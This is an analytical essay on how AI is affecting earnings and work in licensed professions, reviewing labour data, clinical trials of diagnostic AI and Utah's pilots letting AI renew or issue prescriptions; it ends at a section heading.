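Most American studies measure only which occupations AI could affect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked 25,000 Danish workers whether they and their employers used chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants and legal professionals but not doctors or nurses.

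By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, Danish workers who used chatbots earned about the same as similar workers who didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations they studied, or among people who used chatbots daily, even though most Danish workers negotiate their pay every year. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

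Denmark also has fewer young workers in exposed occupations than before. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots than at those that didn't, which is evidence against AI as the cause. This comparison would miss any company that hired fewer beginners because it expected AI to do their work soon, or because it was losing business to a rival that used AI. The Danish records also stop before the much more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

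Some Danish chatbot users changed occupation, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This fits Autor's hope that AI will help people do work they weren't trained for. But those who switched most often moved into office support and IT support, which don't require formal qualifications. A chatbot may help people learn these jobs, but it can't give them the licence they would need to practise law.

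Studies of the whole American workforce have found little effect from AI so far. A report from Yale's Budget Lab, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The lab's October 2026 analysis again found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

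One study found lower pay and no loss of jobs, the reverse of the payroll pattern. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, estimate that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily. The losses were largest among the lowest earners. There was no significant effect on the best-paid workers, who include most doctors and lawyers.

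### Physicians, nurses, lawyers and accountants

So far, the licensed professions do not show the fall seen among translators, freelancers and young office workers. Accountants, most of whom don't need a licence, come closest. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for employees before and after ChatGPT's release look like this:

| | Median pay, May 2022 | Median pay, May 2024 | Change in pay after inflation | Change in number employed |
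|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered nurses | $81,220 | $93,600 | up 7% | up 7% |
| Lawyers | $135,740 | $151,160 | up 4% | up 6% |
| Accountants and auditors | $78,000 | $81,680 | down 3% | up 3% |

The Bureau combines three years of surveys for each figure, which makes recent changes harder to see. The table also does not reflect the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

Accountants rank near the top of the exposure index that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used, and the law reserves little of their work for licence holders, so cheap answers from AI should lower their pay first. But their pay was already lagging behind prices before ChatGPT. It rose by only about 1% in the year to May 2022, while prices rose by 8.6%. Nurses, at the other extreme, do much of their work with their hands, and hospitals were short of them after the pandemic, so their licence may have had little to do with their raises.

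New lawyers were doing well in early 2025, when young people in other occupations exposed to AI were already struggling. The National Association for Law Placement, which tracks American law graduates, found that 93.4% of the class of 2024 had jobs about ten months after graduating, the highest share it had recorded. The median salary rose 5.6% to $95,000. Large US law firms raised their hourly rates by more than 6% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters. These firms mostly serve companies, so their rates are a poor guide to what individuals pay for routine legal work.

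The fall in the return to schooling is almost no evidence of how the value of a law or medical degree has changed. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compare people within the same occupation, and nearly every American lawyer has a law degree and every physician a medical degree. The estimate must therefore come mainly from occupations whose members have different amounts of education, such as managers and secretaries. In addition, about half of lawyers earn more than the survey's old $150,000 cap on recorded earnings. If AI made a law degree less valuable, the effect would be easier to see by comparing lawyers' pay with that of other graduates.

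Most physicians earn too much for the Bureau to publish an exact median. Doximity, a network for doctors, reported that physicians' average pay rose 3.7% in 2024, slightly more than prices. Medicare's payment per unit of a doctor's work had been falling for years. It rose from $32.35 in 2025 to $33.40 for most doctors in 2026, mainly because Congress granted a one-year increase.

At the same time, Medicare cut the units it credits for most procedures and tests by 2.5%, assuming that doctors get faster at them as technology and experience improve. It didn't base the cut on any measurement of AI, and it exempted services paid by time, such as ordinary consultations. But AI could lower doctors' fees in the same way, without any change to their licences.

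## How well AI does clinical work with and without a clinician

Doctors' and nurses' pay has held up so far, but it could still fall if AI becomes good enough at their work. The four views disagree about who would then treat the patient. People who expect fees to collapse assume that patients will do well with AI alone, or with very little checking. Autor's hope for nurses depends on a nurse with AI being able to safely do part of a physician's work. Physicians have a stronger case for making the final decision if they catch AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested all these arrangements since 2024, though many of the models they used were much weaker than those of late 2026.

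### AI in place of the clinician

AMIE is an experimental Google system that holds medical consultations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a video version, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with ten American primary care physicians. Fifteen actors played patients in 100 scripted cases and presented each case to both AMIE and a physician. Twenty other physicians scored the results.

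| | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis among the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Score for guiding the patient through an examination | 72% | 39% |
| Overall score on a checklist for each case | 83% | 68% |
| Average length of the consultation | 8.9 minutes | 9.3 minutes |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance, but the other differences in scores are too large for that.

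A model that reasons at length replies too slowly for a conversation, so AMIE splits the work into three parts. One part talks to the patient and processes only the last five seconds of video. Another reviews a longer stretch and keeps a list of signs, such as a cough at the start of the call. The third tracks possible diagnoses and decides what to ask or examine next. The average wait for a reply was 2.6 seconds, compared with 21.4 seconds in an earlier system.

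The test suited AMIE in some ways. Actors played the patients, and they can imitate a limp but not a heart murmur. The researchers left out children, hospital inpatients and skin problems. The physicians had to keep their cameras off, and they may have guided few examinations because they normally examine patients by hand. AMIE also made mistakes that a physician in the room might have avoided, such as failing to detect that one patient had moved the wrong knee. In separate automated tests, it scored only 24% on recognising tremors, 29% on judging mood and 3% on nystagmus, a flickering of the eyes that can point to a problem in the brain or inner ear.

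*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested an older, text-only version of AMIE with real patients. From April to November 2025, patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, in the days before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks after each visit, physicians read the records of 98 patients to establish the correct diagnosis. AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 56% of them, and the right one was among its first three for 75%. For 90%, the right diagnosis was in a list of up to seven, which is useful to a clinician but much less useful to a patient on her own.

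Physicians who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' treatment plans cheaper and more practical. The comparison was uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient, and most had read AMIE's conversation before the visit. A supervising physician watched every chat and never had to stop one, though in one case the supervisor had to point out that an operation AMIE had described as upcoming had already happened. But the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems, so we can't infer much from it about how safe AMIE would be for unscreened patients.

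Psychiatry seems to be harder for AI. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts on simulated psychiatric patients. On objective measures of competence, the trainees scored 27 percentage points higher on average than Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the models built for medicine, and the experts scored 37 points higher. But the best models sounded more empathetic than the experts, and raters preferred the models' treatment suggestions.

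### Patients who use a chatbot

Adam Mahdi and colleagues at Oxford tested how well people assess medical problems when they use AI without a clinician. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten, covering conditions such as gallstones and anaemia, and asked what was wrong and what to do. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. The others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

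| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right action, such as calling an ambulance | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one, according to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026). In the 30 conversations the researchers read, participants often left out important information or got it wrong, and the models sometimes misled them. On their own, the models were much worse at deciding what to do than at naming the condition. The participants weren't ill, though, and someone with real gallstones might describe the pain more fully.

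Newer models still tend to answer too soon. In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four invented patients who began with short, misspelled messages (*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*). One wrote that he was throwing up and thought it might be food poisoning. Later messages revealed that he had diabetes, had skipped his insulin and was breathing strangely, which suggests ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. Their replies covered food poisoning and dehydration instead, and a patient who felt too sick to keep reading might have gone to bed without getting help.

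In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave advice for home care before the patient had answered any questions. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask questions first, this number fell to zero. But even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medicines at the start. The models did better when the danger was obvious. All of them responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions, and in most cases they corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it. Four cases, each run once per model, are too few to estimate how often such failures happen.

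Larger tests have had similar results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) had 11 models, including GPT-5.5, decide how urgently patients needed care. The models often recommended non-urgent care to patients who needed urgent care. They also often recommended it when a patient hadn't given enough information, instead of asking for more. Hua and colleagues also describe an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions. In more than half of the emergencies, it told the patient to see someone within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

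Better conversation design can help without a better model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) compared a plain chatbot with a Google agent built on the same model. The agent asks about the patient's situation, explains what to expect at the appointment and helps write questions for the clinician. Among 802 American adults, 98.9% of the agent's conversations fitted the patient's health situation, a rate 8.5% higher than the plain chatbot's. Clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with patients' ratings, so patients seem to be poor judges of medical AI, as one would expect with a credence good. The study measured how well people prepared for a visit but not their health afterwards.

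In the Chinese hospital experiment by Chen and colleagues, patients who were offered a chatbot showed no sign of doing worse and were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. All of them still saw a doctor, so the experiment tested AI before a visit, not instead of one.

### Clinical officers and other non-physicians with AI

The largest trial that bears on Autor's proposal took place in Kenya. Clinical officers there have a three-year diploma and already diagnose and prescribe in much of primary care. Penda Health, a private clinic chain in and around Nairobi, had earlier used a program with fixed rules. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the program made staff follow particular national guidelines more closely but couldn't handle the variety of problems they saw.

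Penda's language model reads a clinical officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly gave the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, to about half of 103 clinical officers. The 103 officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The study counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or more advanced care, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis.

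Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI and 2.0% of the others. The two groups were unevenly spread over the 16 clinics. After adjusting for this and for differences between officers, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could reliably detect only a very large benefit.

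AI did improve the officers' notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had it. Patients' spending on antibiotics also fell by 15 cents on average, while the model cost 4 cents per patient. But the officers often disregarded good advice. The experts examined 1,000 cases in which the model had shown a red signal and considered its advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed the advice completely in only 20% of the cases, and the experts thought the officer's choice to follow or reject it was unjustified in 72%.

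In Nigeria, community health workers often revised their care plans after seeing AI's advice, but the changes would hardly have helped their patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 of these workers, who have a three-year diploma and a narrower role than a physician, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*. The workers saw 660 patients between January and May 2025. For each patient, the worker wrote a plan, received a language model's comments and could then revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment and later judged both versions of the plan.

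The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said AI had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But in the part of the study where the physicians didn't know which plans had been revised, they found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The model made 3.75 suggestions per patient, and the workers took about a third of them. Its suggestions about tests and drugs were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's choice as towards it, and the workers were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

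Academic physicians who only read the notes judged both the plans and the revisions more favorably. For 59 selected patients, they found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, while the physicians who had met the patients found errors in 93% and 90%. Abaluck and colleagues think the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or the physicians who had met the patients may have had a better idea of what each one would actually do. If the second explanation is right, the many studies in which experts grade written answers make AI look more useful than it is.

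AI looks better in written tests. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reports that models outscored local clinicians on written cases in Kenya and Rwanda. But a written case already contains the relevant symptoms. In Nigeria, the model received only what the health worker had noticed and recorded. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

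So far, the field trials give Autor's proposal little support, but they don't refute it, because they used models from early 2025 or before and the clinicians were free to ignore the advice. The proposal may also work better for a narrower task than for all of primary care. In *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho*, health workers gave patients their first diabetes drugs with the help of a digital decision tool. More of their patients started and stayed in care than did patients at ordinary clinics, with no apparent harm, but the trial was too small to show whether their blood sugar was better controlled.

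### Physicians with AI

In a trial of 50 American physicians published in 2024, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. In a second trial, which tested 92 physicians on how to manage a patient's treatment, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

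A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, organised the cooperation more carefully. In it, 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT each worked out a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with only traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which wasn't significantly different from either group that worked with it. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review of these trials, points out that a physician with AI doesn't automatically do better than AI alone.

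Emanuel and Khosla argue that human corrections will eventually make the results worse. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose AI is right in 90 cases out of 100. A physician who corrects 3 of the 10 wrong answers but overrules 8 of the right ones ends up with 85 right. Now suppose a better model gets 98 right. If she still overrules about one right answer in eleven, she loses nearly 9 of them and has only 2 wrong answers to fix, so she ends up with about 90 right, eight fewer than the model alone. She would probably learn to overrule the better model less often, but then she would also contribute less.

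Physicians can also trust AI too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin problems with a model's help, unaware that the researchers had included questions the model got wrong. Their answers improved overall, but the model's wrong answers misled them. The form of the advice also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a plain answer or a list of possible diagnoses did no better on radiology cases than those without AI, within the margin of error.

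### Breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI can do better together comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, software rated each image, sent most to one radiologist and the riskier ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0, a program built to read mammograms.

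Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. Multiplying out their figures also gives the number of cancers found at screening, in the first row:

| Per 1,000 women | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 5.0 | about 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared later, before the next screening or within two years | 1.76 | 1.55 |
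| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Healthy women were no more likely to receive a false alarm with AI. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the interim results had already shown a 44% lower reading workload. That is about 112 readings for every 100 women instead of 200.

The benefit to patients is less certain than the gain in detection. Radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening than those without it, but only 0.2 fewer appeared before the next screening, and that difference could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily.

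This arrangement avoids some of the problems in the other trials. Every woman has the same kind of image, so nobody has to take a history, and before any radiologist has formed an opinion, the software decides which images need a second reader. Catalini and colleagues would also expect AI to do well here, because later diagnoses show which readings were right. A radiologist still reads every mammogram, but most no longer need a second one. That would lower the demand for radiologists if they had nothing else to read, though in the United States at least, the number of radiologists has kept growing.

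### Between the right answer and a healthy patient

A patient benefits only if several steps all succeed. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she mentions the decisive symptom, a 95% chance that AI then draws the right conclusion, an 80% chance that she picks this out of a long reply and a 75% chance that she acts on it. The chance that everything goes right is

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 ≈ 46%

A model that never drew a wrong conclusion would raise this figure only to 48%. If the same model asked better questions, so that 95% of patients mentioned the decisive symptom, the figure would be 54%. This may be why models that do very well on written cases have made little difference in clinics.

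Newer systems have improved most at taking the patient's history, which is a large part of diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and interview matched the final one in 66 cases. AMIE scored higher than physicians on history-taking in the video test, and the Boston clinicians compared its notes to those of a third-year medical student. Ordinary chatbots still ask too few questions, but experiments by Hua and by Google show that much of this comes from how developers set them up.

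Video lets AI do more of a physical examination, but not all of it. AMIE scored 75% on the case checklists by text and 83% by video, largely because it could see the patient and ask her to move. It can ask a patient to press on her own belly and watch whether she winces, but it can't listen to her lungs or feel whether her muscles tighten.

Many diagnoses also depend on a test that someone has to carry out. In Boston, a blood test, a scan or something similar confirmed the final diagnosis for 46 of the 98 patients. AI can recommend such a test, but improving the model won't enable it to draw blood. Treatment often requires physical work too, such as stitching a wound or putting in a catheter.

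After the visit, the patient has to take the tablets and come back if they don't work. AI could remind her to do both, and a chatbot has more time than a doctor to explain why they matter. But Chen's patients said they were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice after using a chatbot. The health workers in Lesotho seem to have done better at keeping people in treatment, perhaps because patients dealt with someone they could get to know.

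### Which tasks are losing their scarcity

Put together, the trials suggest that AI is changing clinical tasks roughly like this:

| Task | Usually done by | Is AI making it less scarce? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking about symptoms and writing them up | Physicians and nurses | Yes, if the system asks before it advises |
| Listing likely diagnoses | Physicians and nurse practitioners | Yes, though less so in psychiatry |
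| Reading screening mammograms | Radiologists | Partly, since most need one reader instead of two |
| Explaining an illness to a patient | Physicians and nurses | Largely, but someone has to correct gaps |
| Choosing a plan that is practical and affordable | Physicians and nurse practitioners | Less, since the Boston clinicians did this better |
| Examining by touch, taking blood, operating | Nurses and physicians | No |
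| Noticing a change in mood or a slight tremor | Nurses and physicians | Little so far |

Physicians may therefore lose some of the premium they earn for gathering information and diagnosing disease, which was once a large part of what patients paid them for. If a physician spent six minutes of a 15-minute visit asking about symptoms, and AI's summary cut this to two, she could see 36% more patients. The Boston clinicians said they used AI's summaries to check information instead of gathering it, and spent more of the visit on counselling and treatment. Chen and colleagues describe a separate trial in which a chatbot that took patients' histories beforehand shortened specialists' consultations.

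In Autor and Thompson's model, physicians' pay would fall if AI opened their work to many more people. The Nigerian study suggests that this hasn't happened yet, because health workers using AI still fell far short of physicians. Physicians may have more to fear from a system such as AMIE that conducts the whole interview than from a less qualified colleague who asks AI for advice. Nurse practitioners face the same competition. Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which AMIE did better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians at taking a history and drafting a plan for another physician to approve.

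Registered nurses spend more of the day on work that AI can't do without a body, such as giving injections, dressing wounds and helping patients out of bed. But AI can do some of the work of teaching patients about their illness. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education* reports interviews with nurses whose blood-disease patients learned about their condition from a language model. The nurses introduced the model, read the conversations afterwards and filled in what was missing. Translators moved to similar checking work when machine translation improved, and agencies paid them less for it. A hospital could likewise decide that reviewing a chatbot's explanations takes fewer nursing hours than giving them.

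## Whether the law will let AI practise

In Google's video test, AMIE made the right diagnosis more often than the physicians did, but American pharmacists could not have filled a prescription from it without a clinician's signature. In January 2026, Utah became the first state to waive this rule for an AI system, while other states have banned AI from work such as therapy.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

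The company Doctronic offers a free chatbot that answers health questions and video visits with physicians for $39. In Utah, its AI can also renew prescriptions, authorising more of a medicine when the original prescription has run out. A patient chooses her medicine from a list of about 190, answers some questions and pays $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The AI checks a national pharmacy database to confirm her prescription, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes her to a Doctronic physician. It may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids.

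Utah let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions without rewriting its prescribing law. Since 2024 the state has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the industry's regulator agrees. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) contains the terms, which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the AI only renews listed medicines and the company follows the safety plan. Patients can still sue, and the office can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

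The plan has three phases. In the first, physicians approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI sends renewals itself and physicians check them soon afterwards. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Originally, the whole pilot could move to the second phase after 250 renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state later required 250 renewals for each group of medicines. The change matters because 250 renewals of asthma inhalers would reveal little about how well the AI handles blood thinners.

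### The medical board asks the state to stop

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had begun. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the medicine still works. Without these checks, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for years.

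The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory. The board's chair, Alan Smith, summarised the message as "no, you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

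Physicians have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but it may be weaker for renewals than for other prescriptions. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, points out that doctors aren't paid for renewals that patients request by email, and that these requests add to an already heavy administrative load. Some doctors would lose paid visits if patients no longer had to come in, but others would be glad to give up the task. The dispute also shows that a profession can lose control of a reserved act without the legislature voting on that act. Utah's legislators had only created an office that could grant exceptions.

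The two sides have since moved closer. The office set up a working group with the board, and board members helped develop a later pilot.

### What the first results show

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Multiplying out the percentages gives these figures for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the physicians thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | First physician agreed | about 66 |
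| | First physician wanted more information, second approved the renewal | about 4 |
| | Neither approved on the information available | about 2 |
| Passed the patient to a physician (28) | Physician agreed that this was necessary | about 19 |
| | Physician thought the AI was too cautious | about 9 |

The first physician approved 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, and 97% had approval from at least one physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review.

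The physicians also judged the renewals using only the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about dizziness, the reviewer wouldn't know the patient was dizzy. In the Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues, physicians who had met the patients found far more errors than academics who read only the notes. High agreement in Utah is therefore better evidence that the AI reasons well from the information it has than that it gathers enough information.

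Later company data, which Nonalgorithmic describes, show that patients made 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. This seems inconsistent with the 72% in May, unless the two figures count different things. For example, some people may have given up before the AI made a recommendation. The pilot is also small. Even if Doctronic had charged $4 for every request, it would have earned less than $10,000 in nine months.

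Doctronic reports no adverse events, but a pilot of 600 renewals can't rule out uncommon ones. If nothing goes wrong in n cases, the upper end of the 95% range for the true rate is roughly 3/n, which here is 1 in 200. At that rate, a state that automated 100,000 renewals a year could harm 500 people annually. The company also only has to report harm it knows about, and a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to tell the company.

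The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's three-month status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, records no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary users.

Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which physicians approve each renewal. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026. In late November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as running, which suggests that the state has extended the agreement.

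### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has made a similar agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as common antidepressants. It can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, and must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI's decisions to match physicians' in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system that physicians would disagree with 4% of the time in the long run has only about a 3% chance of passing the first test.

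The bigger step came in October 2026, when Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI can issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their faces. The AI assesses the acne and chooses a cream or gel from a fixed set of treatments. It may not treat severe acne, prescribe tablets, or treat anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that physicians will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for roughly the next 500 after the AI issues them.

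Published accounts of the safeguards differ in part. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician approving each early prescription, then daily reviews in the next stage. The state's FAQ describes two independent physicians and weekly reviews, with at least 95% agreement required before the company can move on. In both accounts, physicians check only a sample of prescriptions in the final stage.

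Acne is a cautious place to start because the drugs are applied to the skin and a mistake is usually reversible. But unlike most renewals, a first prescription requires a diagnosis. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that he also saw promise in using AI to treat urinary tract infections. If AI were allowed to do that, the woman with the bladder infection might get her antibiotic without a clinician looking at her case first.

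Utah has also approved August AI, for routine renewals, and Expect Fitness, which designs exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Neither had started by early October.

### Whether a $4 renewal is good for patients

Supporters point to patients who have no doctor. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to a survey cited in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets in the meantime may stop taking them, so her alternative to a renewal by AI may be no treatment, rather than a careful review by a physician who knows her. But a patient whose doctor renews prescriptions by email for free gains little except speed.

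The price also depends on removing most of the human work. At the $12 assumed earlier, a physician's three-minute check costs three times what the patient pays, but checking only one renewal in ten would cut the average cost to $1.20 per renewal. Doctronic probably loses money while physicians check everything, so it has a strong reason to want the later phases. The agreement could also reduce physicians' fees, because a patient who would have paid Doctronic $39 for a video visit can now get the same renewal for about a tenth of the price.

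Critics worry most about the patient information the AI doesn't have. The pharmacy database shows which medicines a patient has collected, but not her blood tests or her doctor's notes. Suppose she takes metformin for diabetes and her kidneys have begun to fail. A blood test would show that the dose may now be dangerous, but the database would show only that she collects her tablets on time.

The office replied in its memo that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a long queue of requests without looking up recent tests, and pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. The comparisons are fair, but an emergency refill covers a short gap, while the AI may renew a medicine several times. The office itself conceded that records matter most in treating long-term illness, which is what the pilot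 is for.

It considered requiring access to medical records for every renewal, but decided that this would shut out many of the people the pilot was supposed to help. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and ask those who refuse to explain why.

The memo also weakens one of the state's defences. The office argued that missing records mattered less because the list left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo, it proposed requiring recent blood tests for the anti-clotting drugs apixaban and rivaroxaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, all of which were on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since removed it.

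### Who answers for a bad renewal

In May, Doctronic's terms of service still stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. The office objected that the company was now exercising the kind of judgement for which doctors can be sued. The office's current rules forbid companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and require them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside their own money.

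A licensed physician's name also appears on every prescription. According to the state's questions and answers, this means that each order has an accountable practitioner and that the licensing standards for such practitioners are "untouched". But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline physicians for unprofessional conduct if they only lend their names to the AI's renewals and never deal with the patient. A patient who bled after an automatic renewal of her blood thinner could still sue, but the division has given up its usual power to discipline the physician named on the prescription.

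That arrangement raises a puzzle like Lovén's about what a licence certifies when a model does the reasoning. The physician supplies a licence number and can perhaps be sued, but in the last phase she may never have seen the case. Her signature would then be very weak evidence that anyone had checked the decision.

Before the state proposed its changes to the terms of service, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, wrote that the contract was unclear about who is accountable when an error injures a patient. She also warned of "scope creep". According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she argued that once a regulator has accepted an AI system, the company may be able to change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

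Doctronic's own plans are a closer example of this than the acne pilot, which another company runs and the state reviewed separately. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians had found some of its refusals too cautious. That might help patients, but it would make the earlier safety results less relevant, because they came from a more cautious system. Doctronic would also like to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss.

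Utah can't waive federal law, which also limits prescribing to licensed practitioners. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne system may also count as a medical device and so might need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell reporters whether it had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A later administration could decide otherwise. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would remove the doubt by letting AI prescribe if both the state and the FDA approve.

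### Licensing AI like a clinician

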